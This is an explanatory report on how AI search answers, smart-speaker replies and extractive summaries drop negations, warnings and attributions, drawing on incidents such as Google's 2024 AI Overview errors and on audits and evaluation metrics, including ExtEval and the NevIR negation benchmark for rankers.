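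Speech also removes visual framing such as indentation, quotation marks and crossed-out text. If a speaker read out Scocca's block quotation with the paragraphs around it, listeners would hear "That is a lie" but might not be sure where the quotation had begun, and they couldn't glance back to check.

A spoken attribution can make a false claim more believable. When Full Fact asked Google Assistant what fullfact.org said about the Northern Lights, the assistant introduced the false claim with "they say". A listener who knew that Full Fact checks facts would have had more reason to believe it. According to ChannelNews' *Amazon's Alexa Spewing Fake News*, Chris Morris of Full Fact complained that Alexa's error had reached people through "trusted devices that sit in their kitchens and living rooms". Amazon had sold more than 500 million devices with Alexa by 2023, but it said the wrong answers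 had come up only "a very small number of times".

A listener has to pick up a phone or go to a computer to check a spoken answer. In the 2023 experiment by Bink and colleagues, few people checked the source even though it was one click away.

Smart speakers are also easy for young children to use, since asking a question takes no reading or typing. Livdahl said after the incident that she would turn on the Echo's children's mode. XDA Developers cautions that this mode still includes much third-party material, which Amazon may not have checked.

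## Google's AI Overviews, 2024 to 2026: rewritten answers that lose context

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These answers are made of new sentences, whereas featured snippets and Alexa's answers repeated sentences that people had written for web pages.

Rewriting can preserve context that copying would lose. A model can put a "do not" into every sentence, or add a warning from one page to advice from another. But a rewritten answer is harder to check than a copied one, because a reader may not be able to find its sentences by searching the source pages. The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected also cited a median of eight pages each, so there may be several pages to check.

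A wrong overview has lost context only if it left out framing that was in the source. Showing this requires both the source and the answer, but many reports of bad overviews include only the answer.

### The launch errors of May 2024

Soon after the launch, people began posting strange overviews online. One recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza, and another recommended eating rocks. Google's blog post *AI Overviews*, from the end of that month, explains where both ideas came from.

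The glue advice came from a user's joke on the discussion forum Reddit. Google called such material "sarcastic or troll-y content". The advice to eat rocks came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, that a maker of geological software had republished on its website. Google pointed out that practically nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before, and that few pages treat the question seriously. The overview linked to the republished satire, which was one of the only pages on the subject.

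Both sources recommended the absurd action in plain words, so the answers didn't drop a negation or a limit. Readers had to tell from the tone or the setting that the writers were joking. The nearest category is lost attribution, since the answers presented a joker's words as sincere advice. In the rocks example, some of the framing was lost before Google's system read the page. Readers know that The Onion's articles are jokes, but this one was on a software company's website, where they don't expect jokes.

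An answer about Barack Obama is a much clearer case of lost attribution. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asked Google how many Muslim presidents the United States had had, and the overview's answer was one, Obama. It cited a chapter in a scholarly book on religion and American politics. The chapter discussed the false belief that Obama is a Muslim but did not endorse it. As with Scocca's onions, the source only mentioned a claim, and Google presented it as the source's own. Google's post doesn't discuss this answer, though it lists "misinterpreting a nuance of language on the web" among the usual causes of errors.

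Google made more than a dozen changes in response. It limited the use of satire and of forum posts that might give misleading advice, improved its detection of nonsensical questions, and restricted overviews for some health searches. These measures filter out certain kinds of pages and questions, which should prevent the glue and rocks answers. They would do little to prevent the Obama answer, which came from an ordinary question and a scholarly source. A system has to work out the source's stance to answer that question correctly.

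The post also says that overviews are built to show only information backed up by top web results. The rock answer met this standard, since a page that Google ranked highly recommended eating rocks. Google reported finding a policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure counts only content that breaks Google's rules, such as harmful or obscene material, so a false answer about pizza or a president might not be counted. In Google's own tests, overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but the post gives no error rate for either.

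### Twin rates, copied and rewritten

In the twin-birth example from Glassman and colleagues, Google showed a rewritten answer and a copied one on the same results page, so the two can be compared directly. Glassman had searched for "fraternal twins probability with maternal age". The top answer came from Google's experimental generative AI, an early version of what became AI Overviews. It began "the chances of having fraternal twins are", cited the parenting website BabyCenter, and gave the rates for age groups over 35. Further down, the "People also ask" box showed the question "How common are twins by maternal age?" with a list of percentages copied from the same BabyCenter page.

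Neither answer mentioned that the figures covered only assisted reproduction, or that the rate was even higher for women under 35. Fertility clinics often transfer several embryos at once, so the figures don't apply to natural pregnancies.

Both answers left out the same limit, but rewriting made the error worse. The copied answer was incomplete because it gave only numbers, without specifying whom they described, although the question above them suggested women in general. The model added an opening about "the chances of having fraternal twins", which falsely applied the figures to all pregnancies.

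The generated answer then added a claim from another page, that women aged 30 or older are more likely to conceive twins, and gave a plausible explanation. The claim is true of natural pregnancies, but here it seemed to confirm figures that a different page had given for a different group. A system that copies a single passage can't combine sources in this misleading way.

The copied list seemed to confirm the rates again because its slightly different formatting hid that the numbers and source were the same. Glassman found the rates surprisingly high but saw no contradiction that would prompt her to check them. She discovered the limit only after clicking the link under the copied answer, when her browser scrolled to the extracted lines and highlighted them, close to the note about assisted reproduction. With a generated sentence, there may be no single passage for the browser to scroll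 to.

Nobody outside Google can say why the model left out younger women. Glassman and colleagues suggest that the model may have repeated an omission in its source material, or that Google may have used its data about Glassman, who was signed in and over 35 herself.

### Liver tests and pancreatic cancer

In January 2026 the Guardian, a British newspaper, published an investigation into health advice in AI Overviews. One example was the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The overview gave many numbers with little context and did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, a follow-up Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner.

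Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a health charity, told the Guardian that the numbers might not be the right ones for a reader's test. She also objected that the overview didn't warn people that they can have normal results and still have serious liver disease. Even if every number were correct, a patient without that warning could see a normal result, feel reassured and skip a follow-up appointment.

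The liver answer is good evidence that a missing caution can be dangerous, but it is unclear whether the overview dropped these cautions or its source never had them. Talk Android traces the numbers to the website of Max Healthcare, an Indian hospital company, and assumes that Google took them out of context, but this is weak evidence. If the hospital's page explained that the ranges vary between patients, the overview left that explanation out. If the page contained only a table of numbers, the overview repeated its source's omission.

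The Guardian also found an overview that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists called this the opposite of the right advice, because patients need enough calories to withstand treatment. The published facts aren't enough to classify the error. It would be a reversal if a source had recommended the opposite. Guidance for the general public often recommends eating less fat, so the model may have applied advice for healthy people to cancer patients, which would be a lost limit. It may also have written a sentence that no source supported.

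Google removed the overviews for the liver search and for a nearly identical one about "liver function tests". The Guardian then tried slight variations, such as "lft reference range", and still got overviews. For the two original searches, Gizmodo found short excerpts from ordinary results instead. These excerpts can also lose context, but they don't merge several pages into one list.

The British Liver Trust identified the liver problem in early 2025 and raised its concerns together with other health organizations. Google acted on the two searches about a year later, after a newspaper had published them.

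Google declined to comment on individual removals. It told the Guardian that when overviews "miss some context", it works on broad improvements and takes action under its policies where appropriate. Nayak had used similar terms in 2022 to explain a specific error, the seizure snippet, whereas this statement was general. When asked why other overviews about cancer and mental health remained, Google said that they linked to well-known and reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. Using a reputable source does little to prevent lost context, because the dangerous seizure list also came from a reputable hospital.

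### Disclaimers behind a button

In February 2026 the Guardian looked at the warnings that Google itself adds to medical overviews. According to the Irish Examiner's reprint, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, users saw no disclaimer when an overview first appeared. They had to click "Show more" and read to the end of the longer text, where Google said in a smaller, lighter font that the information was "for informational purposes only", that they should consult a professional for medical advice, and that AI responses may include mistakes.

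Google did not dispute the disclaimer's position or size. It replied that overviews frequently mention seeking medical attention in the summary itself, "when appropriate". Sonali Sharma, a researcher at Stanford University, argued that a complete-looking answer at the top of the page reassures people and so discourages them from clicking "Show more". Tom Bishop of Anthony Nolan, a blood cancer charity, wanted the disclaimer to come first and be the same size as the rest of the text.

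A more prominent disclaimer might make people check more often, but it would not restore what an overview left out. Someone reading the liver ranges needs to know that normal results don't rule out liver disease, and they can't learn that from a general note that AI makes mistakes. Readers also can't use a note that appears under every medical answer to tell whether a particular overview kept its source's cautions.

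### Counting safeguards in pregnancy and baby-care answers

Single incidents can't show how often overviews drop warnings. To measure that, researchers would have to list the cautions on each source page and check which ones reached the answer. Birkun and Gautam did this for one caution in featured snippets, the instruction to call emergency services. The large audits of AI Overviews don't measure how often warnings are dropped.

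Hu and colleagues ran their 1,508 queries on April 8 and 9, 2025, using a program that imitated a searcher in New York. Of these, 1,037 were questions people had typed into Bing. The other 471 were 157 yes-or-no questions, each worded in neutral, positive and negative versions, such as whether infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for them and whether it is unsafe. Google showed an overview for 84% of the queries and a featured snippet for 32.5%.

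Two people then looked for safeguards, by which Hu and colleagues mean advice to consult a health professional. They found an explicit safeguard, such as "it's important to discuss with" a doctor, in 9% of the overviews and a weaker suggestion in another 2%. For featured snippets, the shares were 4% and 2%, which total 7% when added before rounding.

The annotators did not check the source pages for cautions, and such advice is a poor indicator of whether an overview kept them. An overview could repeat every warning on its source page and still count as having no safeguard if none of the warnings mentioned a doctor, while one that dropped every specific warning could pass by ending with "ask your doctor". Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for which questions need a safeguard. Parents who ask how long baby acne lasts may not need to be sent to a doctor, so the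 89% of overviews without a safeguard were not all deficient.

Google showed both an overview and a snippet for 322 searches, and the two answers were inconsistent in 32% of these pairs. Most of the inconsistencies were in numbers, such as how many weeks something lasts, but some concerned conditions and risks.

| Question | AI Overview | Featured snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Can pregnant women eat ice cream? | Yes, if it is pasteurized and contains no raw eggs. | Enjoy it like other sugary treats. |
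| Can a baby sleep with a pacifier? | It is generally safe. | Breastfed babies should wait three or four weeks, until feeding goes well. |
| Is feta unsafe during pregnancy? | It can be unsafe. | Feta is on a list of safe dairy foods. |

The rewritten answer about ice cream includes limits that the copied one lacks, but the reverse is true for pacifiers, so neither method is reliably better at including conditions. Both feta answers could come from sound pages, since the danger Hu and colleagues describe comes from cheese made with unpasteurized milk. A snippet that omits this condition would be unsafe for some readers. But the two answers may rest on different pages, so comparing them can't establish that either one dropped something from its source.

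One of their examples does show a negation lost within a single answer. Google often highlights the part of an answer it considers most relevant. For the question "Is it unsafe for you to eat brie when pregnant?", the full answer on the screen told women that they "should avoid" soft cheeses with a white coating. The highlight began just after those two words, so someone who read only the highlighted text saw a description of cheeses and no advice against them. When Hu and colleagues compared only the highlighted parts of the paired answers, inconsistency rose from 32% to 41%.

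### Checking claims against the cited pages

In their audit, Xu and colleagues compared overviews with their sources, but they started from the claims in the overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, checked those claims and sorted them into five groups.

| Label | Share of claims | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A cited page states the claim directly. |
| Vague | 4.4% | The pages support it in broader terms. |
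| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The cited pages conflict. |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | A cited page contradicts the claim. |
| Omitted | 7.0% | No cited page addresses it. |

Reversals of fact should fall under "incorrect". One example is an overview's claim that Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon in 2026, orbits the Moon. According to a page the overview cited, the spacecraft would not "even go into lunar orbit" but would loop around the Moon. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,609 incorrect claims are reversals like this and how many are wrong dates or names.

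The checker seems dependable for what it tests. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98. The overall figure of 11% unsupported claims is less certain, because the researchers could not read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. The checker also wrongly marked some live weather figures as unsupported, because the forecasts had changed by the time it read the pages.

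Applied to the 2024 launch errors, the same method would rate the advice to eat rocks as supported, because the cited page supports it word for word. It could not check the glue advice against its source, because Reddit is among the sites it skips. It might catch the Obama error if the model read the whole chapter and identified the claim as a false belief that the chapter was describing.

The method can't detect a dropped caution. It also isn't designed to check whether an attribution was kept, because its rules for extracting claims cover statements about the world and exclude statements about the source. The program clicked "Show more" before saving each overview, so it captured text that many users never open.

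### Comparing health answers with physicians' expectations

A later audit does check for missing content. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions between September 16 and 18, 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's test for chatbots, for which physicians wrote separate grading criteria for each question. Some criteria describe what a good answer should include, and others list mistakes it should avoid. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

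A language model graded the overviews. They earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and the symptoms that call for urgent help. Missing content, rather than false statements, also accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points. The physicians had named specific wrong or harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 questions, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one of these claims.

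Overviews therefore leave out much of what physicians want patients to know. The scores are probably harsh, because the criteria were meant for longer answers than Google's, which averaged 283 words. The scores also compare overviews with the physicians' list rather than the cited pages, so they don't show whether a missing caveat was on any of those pages.

Agnoli and colleagues separately tested whether the cited pages supported the overviews' statements, using a program that judges whether a text supports a statement. After correcting for the program's known errors, they estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements they could check had support (margin of error 45.3% to 68.6%). Xu and colleagues had found 89% overall and 94.8% for health. The gap is too large to reflect a decline within a few months. The two teams used different checkers, and the HealthBench questions were longer and harder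 than trending searches. Only 74 of the trending health searches had produced an overview.

One of the unsupported statements was an instruction to a parent to keep a child awake after the child bumped their head. The model's error was adding advice that none of the cited pages contained, rather than removing anything from them.

In the audit, overviews whose statements had better support in the cited pages were no more accurate or complete, and overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or may write an answer first and then look for matching pages, but they could not tell which. If the model does write first, it may never have used a caution that appears on the cited page but not in the overview. The text of a featured snippet, by contrast, does come from the page.

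Google has said that overviews recommend medical attention when appropriate. The study also included 413 questions about possible emergencies, and 94.9% of the overviews for these referred people to care with suitable urgency. Hu and colleagues found safeguards in a low share of overviews, but they studied everyday questions a year and a half earlier. Overviews now seem much better at giving the most obvious warning, to get help in an emergency, than at including the specific caveats that a particular patient needs.

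### Liability and calls for standards

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews, according to Bonk's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google was challenging the ruling by mid-June.

Liability for false claims covers some losses of context more easily than others. The answer about Obama made a false statement about a person, and the generated answer about twins gave false odds. The liver overview is harder to judge because each range might be correct for some laboratory and some patient. If an overview had repeated the seizure list, it would have given commands rather than claims. A person harmed by such an answer would need to argue that leaving out a warning can be as wrongful as stating a falsehood.

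Health charities have asked for rules that cover more than false statements. In November 2026 the British Liver Trust, now called Liver UK (2026), signed an open letter to Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, along with Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and others. The letter asks the government to set safety standards for AI-generated health information, ensure it is based on trusted British sources, and monitor its effects on patients. Better sources would help with errors that come from satire and forum jokes, but would not have prevented the error about Obama, where the overview misrepresented a sound book chapter.

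## A test of 1,600 extractive summaries: copied sentences that mislead

Extractive summaries can mislead even though they copy sentences word for word. Researchers long regarded them as the safe kind of summary because a program that only copies sentences can't make up facts, and some automatic tests of faithfulness assumed that copied text is faithful. People can also mislead by copying exact words. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (2023) deals with headlines that quote a speaker accurately but change the meaning, a practice called contextomy.

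Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption on 100 randomly chosen news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They collected summaries of each article from 16 extractive systems and found at least one of five problems in 484 of the 1,600 summaries, or 30.3%. The systems all date from 2022 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current language models.

Two of the study's authors, both doctoral students, and two undergraduates labeled the summaries over about three months. Each summary went to two of the four, who labeled it separately, with the copied text underlined in the article, and then compared their answers.

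### Five kinds of problem

Two of the problems concern coreference, in which several expressions refer to the same thing, as "Scocca" and "he" can. Two others concern the links between discourse units, the clause-sized pieces of a text. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) explains the theory behind these units. The theory represents a text as a tree, joins the units with labeled relations such as contrast, condition and elaboration, and marks some units as central and others as supplementary.

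The sentence "Feta is safe during pregnancy if it comes from pasteurized milk" has two units: a central claim that feta is safe and a supplementary condition about the milk. A system that keeps only the central units would therefore tend to drop the limits on a claim.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "he" or "that" refers to something different than in the article. | 3.9% |
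| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has nothing clear to refer to. | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or sentence fragment connects to the wrong text and suggests a false relation. | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or fragment lacks the text it depends on. | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | The selection leaves a false impression in some other way. | 4.9% |

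The shares add up to more than 30.3% because some summaries had several problems. By the study's definitions, only the two "incorrect" types produce a summary that the source does not entail, and at most 81 summaries (5%) had either type. So a perfect entailment test would have passed at least 403 of the 484 faulty summaries.

Copying prevented most outright falsehoods. Earlier research on the same news collection found that about 30% of abstractive summaries were not entailed by their articles. That figure is fairly compared with the 5%, since the 30.3% includes milder problems.

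### Trash on Mount Everest

One of the articles describes an Indian army expedition. It begins with the fact that most people who try to climb Everest don't reach the top. The next two sentences are "But they do leave their trash. Thousands of pounds of it." The sentence after those starts with "That's why" and gives the army team's plan to bring down at least 4,000 kilograms of waste.

One system kept the opening sentence and the "That's why" sentence but skipped the part about trash between them. Readers of the summary would think the army was going up because so many climbers fail. This error is called incorrect coreference, since "that" now refers to the wrong fact.

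Another system copied discourse units instead of whole sentences. It put "More than 200 climbers have died" right before "to clean up the trash", so the climbers seem to have died collecting garbage. In the article, they died trying to climb the mountain. A third summary started with "But they do leave their trash", so readers could not tell who "they" were or what the "but" contrasted with.

### Which problems amount to a lost warning

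Discourse errors are the closest to a lost warning, because a contrast or condition often carries the warning. The study's example of incomplete discourse is more serious than the label suggests, since the summary repeats a claim that the article corrected. The CNN article said early news reports had called the five Busby sisters the first all-female quintuplets born in the United States. It then corrected those reports, because a user had pointed CNN to clippings about quintuplet girls born in Texas in 1959. The summary included only "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets".

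Zhang and colleagues object that the summary omits "born in the U.S.", but they don't mention that it also omits "Early news reports said" and the correction. The summary is therefore a reversal, like the onion snippet, and restoring "born in the U.S." would not make it true.

The penny challenge involves a coreference error, because "the challenge" referred to different things in the article and in Alexa's answer. Correcting the reference would have helped, but the typology has no separate label for the missing warning, "do NOT attempt this!"

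It would also have trouble with the seizure list, whose items contain no linking words. The annotators looked for discourse problems only where a linking word or a fragment signaled one. They ignored unstated relations between sentences, which were rare in their articles and hard to agree on. The relation between a "Do not" heading and the items below it is also unstated.

An annotator could still have marked the list as "other misleading information". The study's example in this category is a summary about a steak-eating contest. It introduces a group of football players and wrestlers, then reports a lopsided result, but leaves out the 124-pound woman who beat them. This category depends heavily on what the annotator notices. At least one annotator chose it for 149 summaries, but the study counts only the 79 for which both did.

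News stories also contain few instructions. The 30.3% therefore can't show how often extraction turns a warning into advice.

### Why the best-matching summaries had the most problems

Researchers often score a summary with ROUGE, a set of measures that count the words and phrases it shares with a human-written summary (*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, 2025). Two of the 16 systems, called oracles, use the human summary to pick the parts of the article that overlap with it most. Oracles can't summarize an article that has no human summary, but they show how high an extractive system could score.

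| System | What it copies | Overlap in word pairs (ROUGE-2, out of 100) | Average number of problem types per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (discourse) | Discourse units that best match the human summary | 33.4 | 1.04 |
| Oracle | Sentences that best match the human summary | 25.1 | 0.63 |
| MatchSumm | Sentences chosen by a trained model | 15.4 | 0.22 |
| Lead3 | The first three sentences | 13.0 | 0.05 |

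The oracles had the most problems of the 16 systems. Zhang and colleagues explain that the sentence oracle often takes sentences from the middle of an article, where a "he" or "but" is more likely to depend on earlier text. Lead3 had the fewest problems because it takes an article's first three sentences, which follow one another and don't depend on earlier text. Lead3 would still drop any caution that comes later, but that omission would rarely count as an error under the labels.

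Cutting the text into smaller pieces did not help by itself. The discourse oracle had more incorrect discourse than any other system, even though it followed rules about which units belong together. A system that copies units smaller than a sentence can drop an "if" clause that copying the whole sentence would keep. Each join between fragments can also create a false connection, as with the dead climbers and the trash.

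Among the 14 other systems, those with more overlap with a human summary tended to have fewer problems, with a correlation of about −0.75 calculated from the study's published averages. Overlap is not harmful in itself, but trouble arose when a system selected text for overlap alone.

### Why overlap and entailment scores miss these errors

Dropping a negation lowers a summary's ROUGE score only a little. Suppose the human summary is "Do not hold the person down" and the system's version is "Hold the person down". All four of the system's words match, and they cover four of the six words in the human summary. The usual single-word ROUGE score, which balances these two fractions, is 0.8 out of 1. "Never restrain someone having a seizure" is correct but scores zero because it shares no words with the human summary.

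*Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) describes the same weakness, in which adding a few negations to a summary can reverse its meaning but leave its score high. Newer metrics that use language models handle paraphrases better but can also underrate negation. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023), one such metric, BLEURT, gave a negated sentence a fairly high score of 0.67.

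Zhang and colleagues measured how well five existing metrics and their own, ExtEval, correlated with the number of problem types that people found in each summary. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

| Metric | What it checks | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | Word pairs shared with a human summary | −0.04 |
| DAE | Whether the article entails each grammatical link between words | 0.05 |
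| FactCC | Whether the article entails each sentence | 0.11 |
| QuestEval | Whether the article and summary give the same answers to questions | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | Whether the summary's words resemble the article's words in context | 0.37 |
| ExtEval | Four signs of missing context or bias | 0.54 |

The entailment metrics failed largely because of their design. FactCC's training data included unaltered source sentences as examples of faithful summaries, so it learned to rate copied sentences as faithful. DAE checks links within a sentence, but the errors in extractive summaries occur between sentences or fragments. BERTScore may do better because its embedding of each word depends on the surrounding text, so a copied word can have a different embedding in a new context.

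### How ExtEval works

ExtEval adds up four scores. The first three are either 0 or 1, and the last can be anything in between.

ExtEval checks for incorrect coreference by running a program on the article and the summary that groups expressions referring to the same thing. If "they" belongs to one group in the article and a different one in the summary, ExtEval reports an error. It checks for incomplete coreference by looking at the first expression in each of the summary's groups. A pronoun or a phrase like "the man" there is suspicious if the article introduced the person earlier.

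The discourse check uses a list of linking terms, including "but", "however", "so" and "also". It reports a problem if the summary contains one of these terms without the neighboring sentence it needs, or contains a discourse unit without the unit before it in the same sentence. It can't distinguish incorrect discourse from incomplete discourse. The last part measures how much the average sentiment of the summary's sentences differs from the article's.

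The discourse check worked best, correlating at 0.61 with the human labels for incomplete discourse. The sentiment check correlated at only 0.14 with the labels for other misleading information. ExtEval was right in 28 of the 32 cases where it reported incorrect coreference, but it missed more than half of the coreference errors that people had found. A simple program that replaced the misleading word with the correct name or phrase fixed 16 of the 28.

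The overall correlation of 0.54 probably overstates how well ExtEval works, because its word lists contain terms that were common in the articles used for the test. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on summaries by four extractive systems from another collection. Its correlation there was only 0.10, compared with 0.13 for BERTScore, although they thought the results showed good generalization.

ExtEval would also miss many lost warnings. It would probably catch the quintuplet summary, which lacks the unit before the copied one. But if a system dropped "if it comes from pasteurized milk" from the end of the feta sentence, the discourse check would not flag the omission, because it checks only for a missing earlier unit. With the seizure list, ExtEval might at most flag "the person" as unclear, since no part of it checks for a missing "do not".

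### Later tests

*StrucSum* (Yuan, Hong and Zhang, 2025) examined part of the problem with newer systems, using language models to pick the most important sentences from long documents. Human raters gave GPT-4o-mini's summaries of biomedical papers 3.61 out of 5 for faithfulness, and 3.95 when the prompt also listed, for each sentence, which others had similar meanings. The human evaluation was small, and the ratings can't be converted into an error rate to compare with the 30.3%.

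In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied answers that models wrote in their own words instead of copying. They put 11,200 questions to ten models that search the web, including GPT-5, and had another model compare 761,495 citing sentences with the cited pages. They judged that 30.6% of the citations distorted their source. This figure is similar to Zhang and colleagues' only by coincidence, since the two studies counted different things.

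Seo and colleagues used a scale with intermediate levels for claims that lose a qualifier or reverse direction, but few citations received those ratings. Most were either fully supported or not supported at all, so fabrication seems to have been the more common failure in these models. But like the audit by Xu and colleagues, the study checked only the sentences in the answers, so it could miss a dropped warning.

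Some researchers still treat copying as a guarantee of faithfulness. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) promote word-for-word extraction from research papers as question answering without hallucinations. They score it by how many of the extracted words match the words that researchers highlighted, which doesn't test whether the extract misleads. *LexLattice* (2026) leaves factual consistency out of its evaluation because extractive systems are supposedly "near-perfectly grounded in the source".

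Evaluators may also ignore omissions on purpose. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reprints the instructions for a language model that checked medical notes in real use. The model was instructed not to flag information that was in the transcript but missing from the note.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tested whether programs can detect omissions. They made 80 pairs of summaries in which one summary included a particular fact and the other left it out. In 24 pairs, that fact was a qualification. The best existing type of detector they tried, which checks whether the summary entails the fact, scored 0.640 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

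Their own method changes the fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should drop more if the summary includes the fact. This method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the model. However, harmless rewording of the source also changed the probabilities, and after a correction for this, a simpler version of the method scored only 0.591 to 0.624. The fact must also be specified in advance, so the method could check for a missing warning only after a person or another program had found it in the source.

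## Tests of negation in search rankers and language models

The seizure snippet lost its "do not" somewhere between the hospital's page and the screen. A program can also receive a full warning and misinterpret it, which is a separate problem that needs a different fix. Even a model that handles "never" perfectly can't apply one that ended up in another chunk, and keeping every heading attached to its list does little good if the model ignores the heading.

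Researchers test for misread negation by giving a program texts with the negation intact and checking whether it affects the output. They have tested both rankers, which order documents by how well they fit a question, and the language models that write answers.

### Pairs of documents that differ by a negation

Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023), in *NevIR*, built a test for rankers from CondaQA, an older collection of natural paragraphs containing a negation, along with versions that people edited to paraphrase the negation, change its scope or undo it. Weller and colleagues discarded the paraphrases, which left 2,556 pairs of nearly identical paragraphs that differ in meaning. In one pair, the original paragraph describes how steel replaced nickel in coins, "except in the United States and Canada". In the edited version, steel replaced nickel in those two countries as well.

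For each paragraph, paid workers then wrote one question that the other paragraph in the pair could not answer. They could not use any word that appeared in only one of the two paragraphs, because a ranker could then have found the right paragraph by matching that word.

The ranker scores both paragraphs for both questions and gets credit for a pair only if it puts the right paragraph first each time. Random guessing gets each question right half the time, so it gets ½ × ½, or 25%, of the pairs right. A ranker that ignores negation does much worse. Because the two paragraphs are almost identical and the questions are similar, it tends to put the same paragraph first both times. That ranking is right for one question and wrong for the other, so it earns no credit. A score near zero is therefore a sign that the ranker consistently prefers one paragraph, rather than that it gets both questions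 wrong.

### A small example with numbers

Many rankers compare embeddings by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the first number measures how much a text is about cast-iron pans, and the second is positive for harm and negative for safety.

Document A reads "Soap damages a cast-iron pan" and document B reads "Soap does not damage a cast-iron pan". Only A answers the question "What damages a cast-iron pan?", which has the embedding (1, 0.5), and only B answers "What is safe to use on a cast-iron pan?", which has the embedding (1, −0.5).

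One ranker's embeddings, which are (0.90, 0.01) for A and (0.85, −0.01) for B, barely reflect the "not". The gap between 0.90 and 0.85 comes from incidental differences in wording. Another ranker's embeddings are (0.90, 0.20) for A and (0.85, −0.20) for B.

| Ranker | Question | Score of A | Score of B | Document ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely registers "not" | What damages the pan? | 0.905 | 0.845 | A (right) |
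| Barely registers "not" | What is safe? | 0.895 | 0.855 | A (wrong) |
| Registers "not" | What damages the pan? | 1.00 | 0.75 | A (right) |
| Registers "not" | What is safe? | 0.80 | 0.95 | B (right) |

B wins the second question only if half the gap between the second numbers is larger than A's accidental lead of 0.05. The gap is 0.02 for the first ranker and 0.40 for the second, so only the second ranker passes. The first ranker gives the two questions clearly different embeddings but still fails, because its embeddings of the documents are too similar.

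Weller and colleagues found the same thing in real systems, which gave the two paragraphs of a pair nearly identical embeddings. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to training, which pushes apart the embeddings of texts with different content. A statement and its negation have almost the same content, so their embeddings stay close.

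### Results by type of ranker

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test, got nearly the same scores as the original and added newer models.

| Type of ranker | How it compares question and document | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight | 2.0% |
| Learned word weights | Counts words, with weights and related words from a trained model | 7.9% to 9.9% |
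| Late interaction | Compares one embedding for each piece of a word | 12.8% to 19.8% |
| Bi-encoder | Compares one embedding for the question with one for the document | 6.5% to 39.0% |
| Cross-encoder | Processes the question and document together | 24.9% to 65.2% |
| Language model as re-ranker | Receives the question and the documents in a prompt and puts the documents in order | 11.4% to 77.3% |
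| Guessing | | 25% |
| People | | 100% |

TF-IDF scored 2.0% because the test did not let workers use the words that would have distinguished the paragraphs. A program that only counts words therefore had almost no basis for choosing between them. It got a few pairs right through near matches such as "version" and "versions".

Bi-encoders are meant to go beyond matching words, but the best of them, GritLM, scored only 39.0%. GritLM can also generate text, and van den Elsen and colleagues suggest that this may have helped. OpenAI's larger embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, scored 22.6%, slightly below guessing.

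Within some model families, larger versions scored higher. MonoT5, a cross-encoder, scored 27.7% in its smallest version and 50.6% in its largest. But the best cross-encoder, from Jina AI, scored 65.2% with 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while RankLlama scored 31.6% with 7 billion. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that Jina's training data contained more negation, or better examples of it.

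OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored highest at 77.3%. GPT-4o scored 70.1%. Some of their mistakes involved more than negation. One pair also required deciding whether an invitation to an "informal" exhibition meant that the event was officially organized.

The 100% figure for people comes from a small sample. Weller and colleagues had three people rank ten randomly chosen pairs, and none made a mistake. Even if each person saw different pairs, 30 correct answers out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of about 90%, which is still well above any ranker in the table.

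### Why it helps to process the question and document together

A bi-encoder computes a document's embedding before anyone asks a question, so it can't select details by their relevance to the question. It compresses a paragraph of about 113 words into one list of numbers, and a single "not" changes that list very little. A cross-encoder processes the question and the document together, so it can connect "safe to use" in the question directly with "does not damage" in the document and give that phrase weight because the question depends on it.

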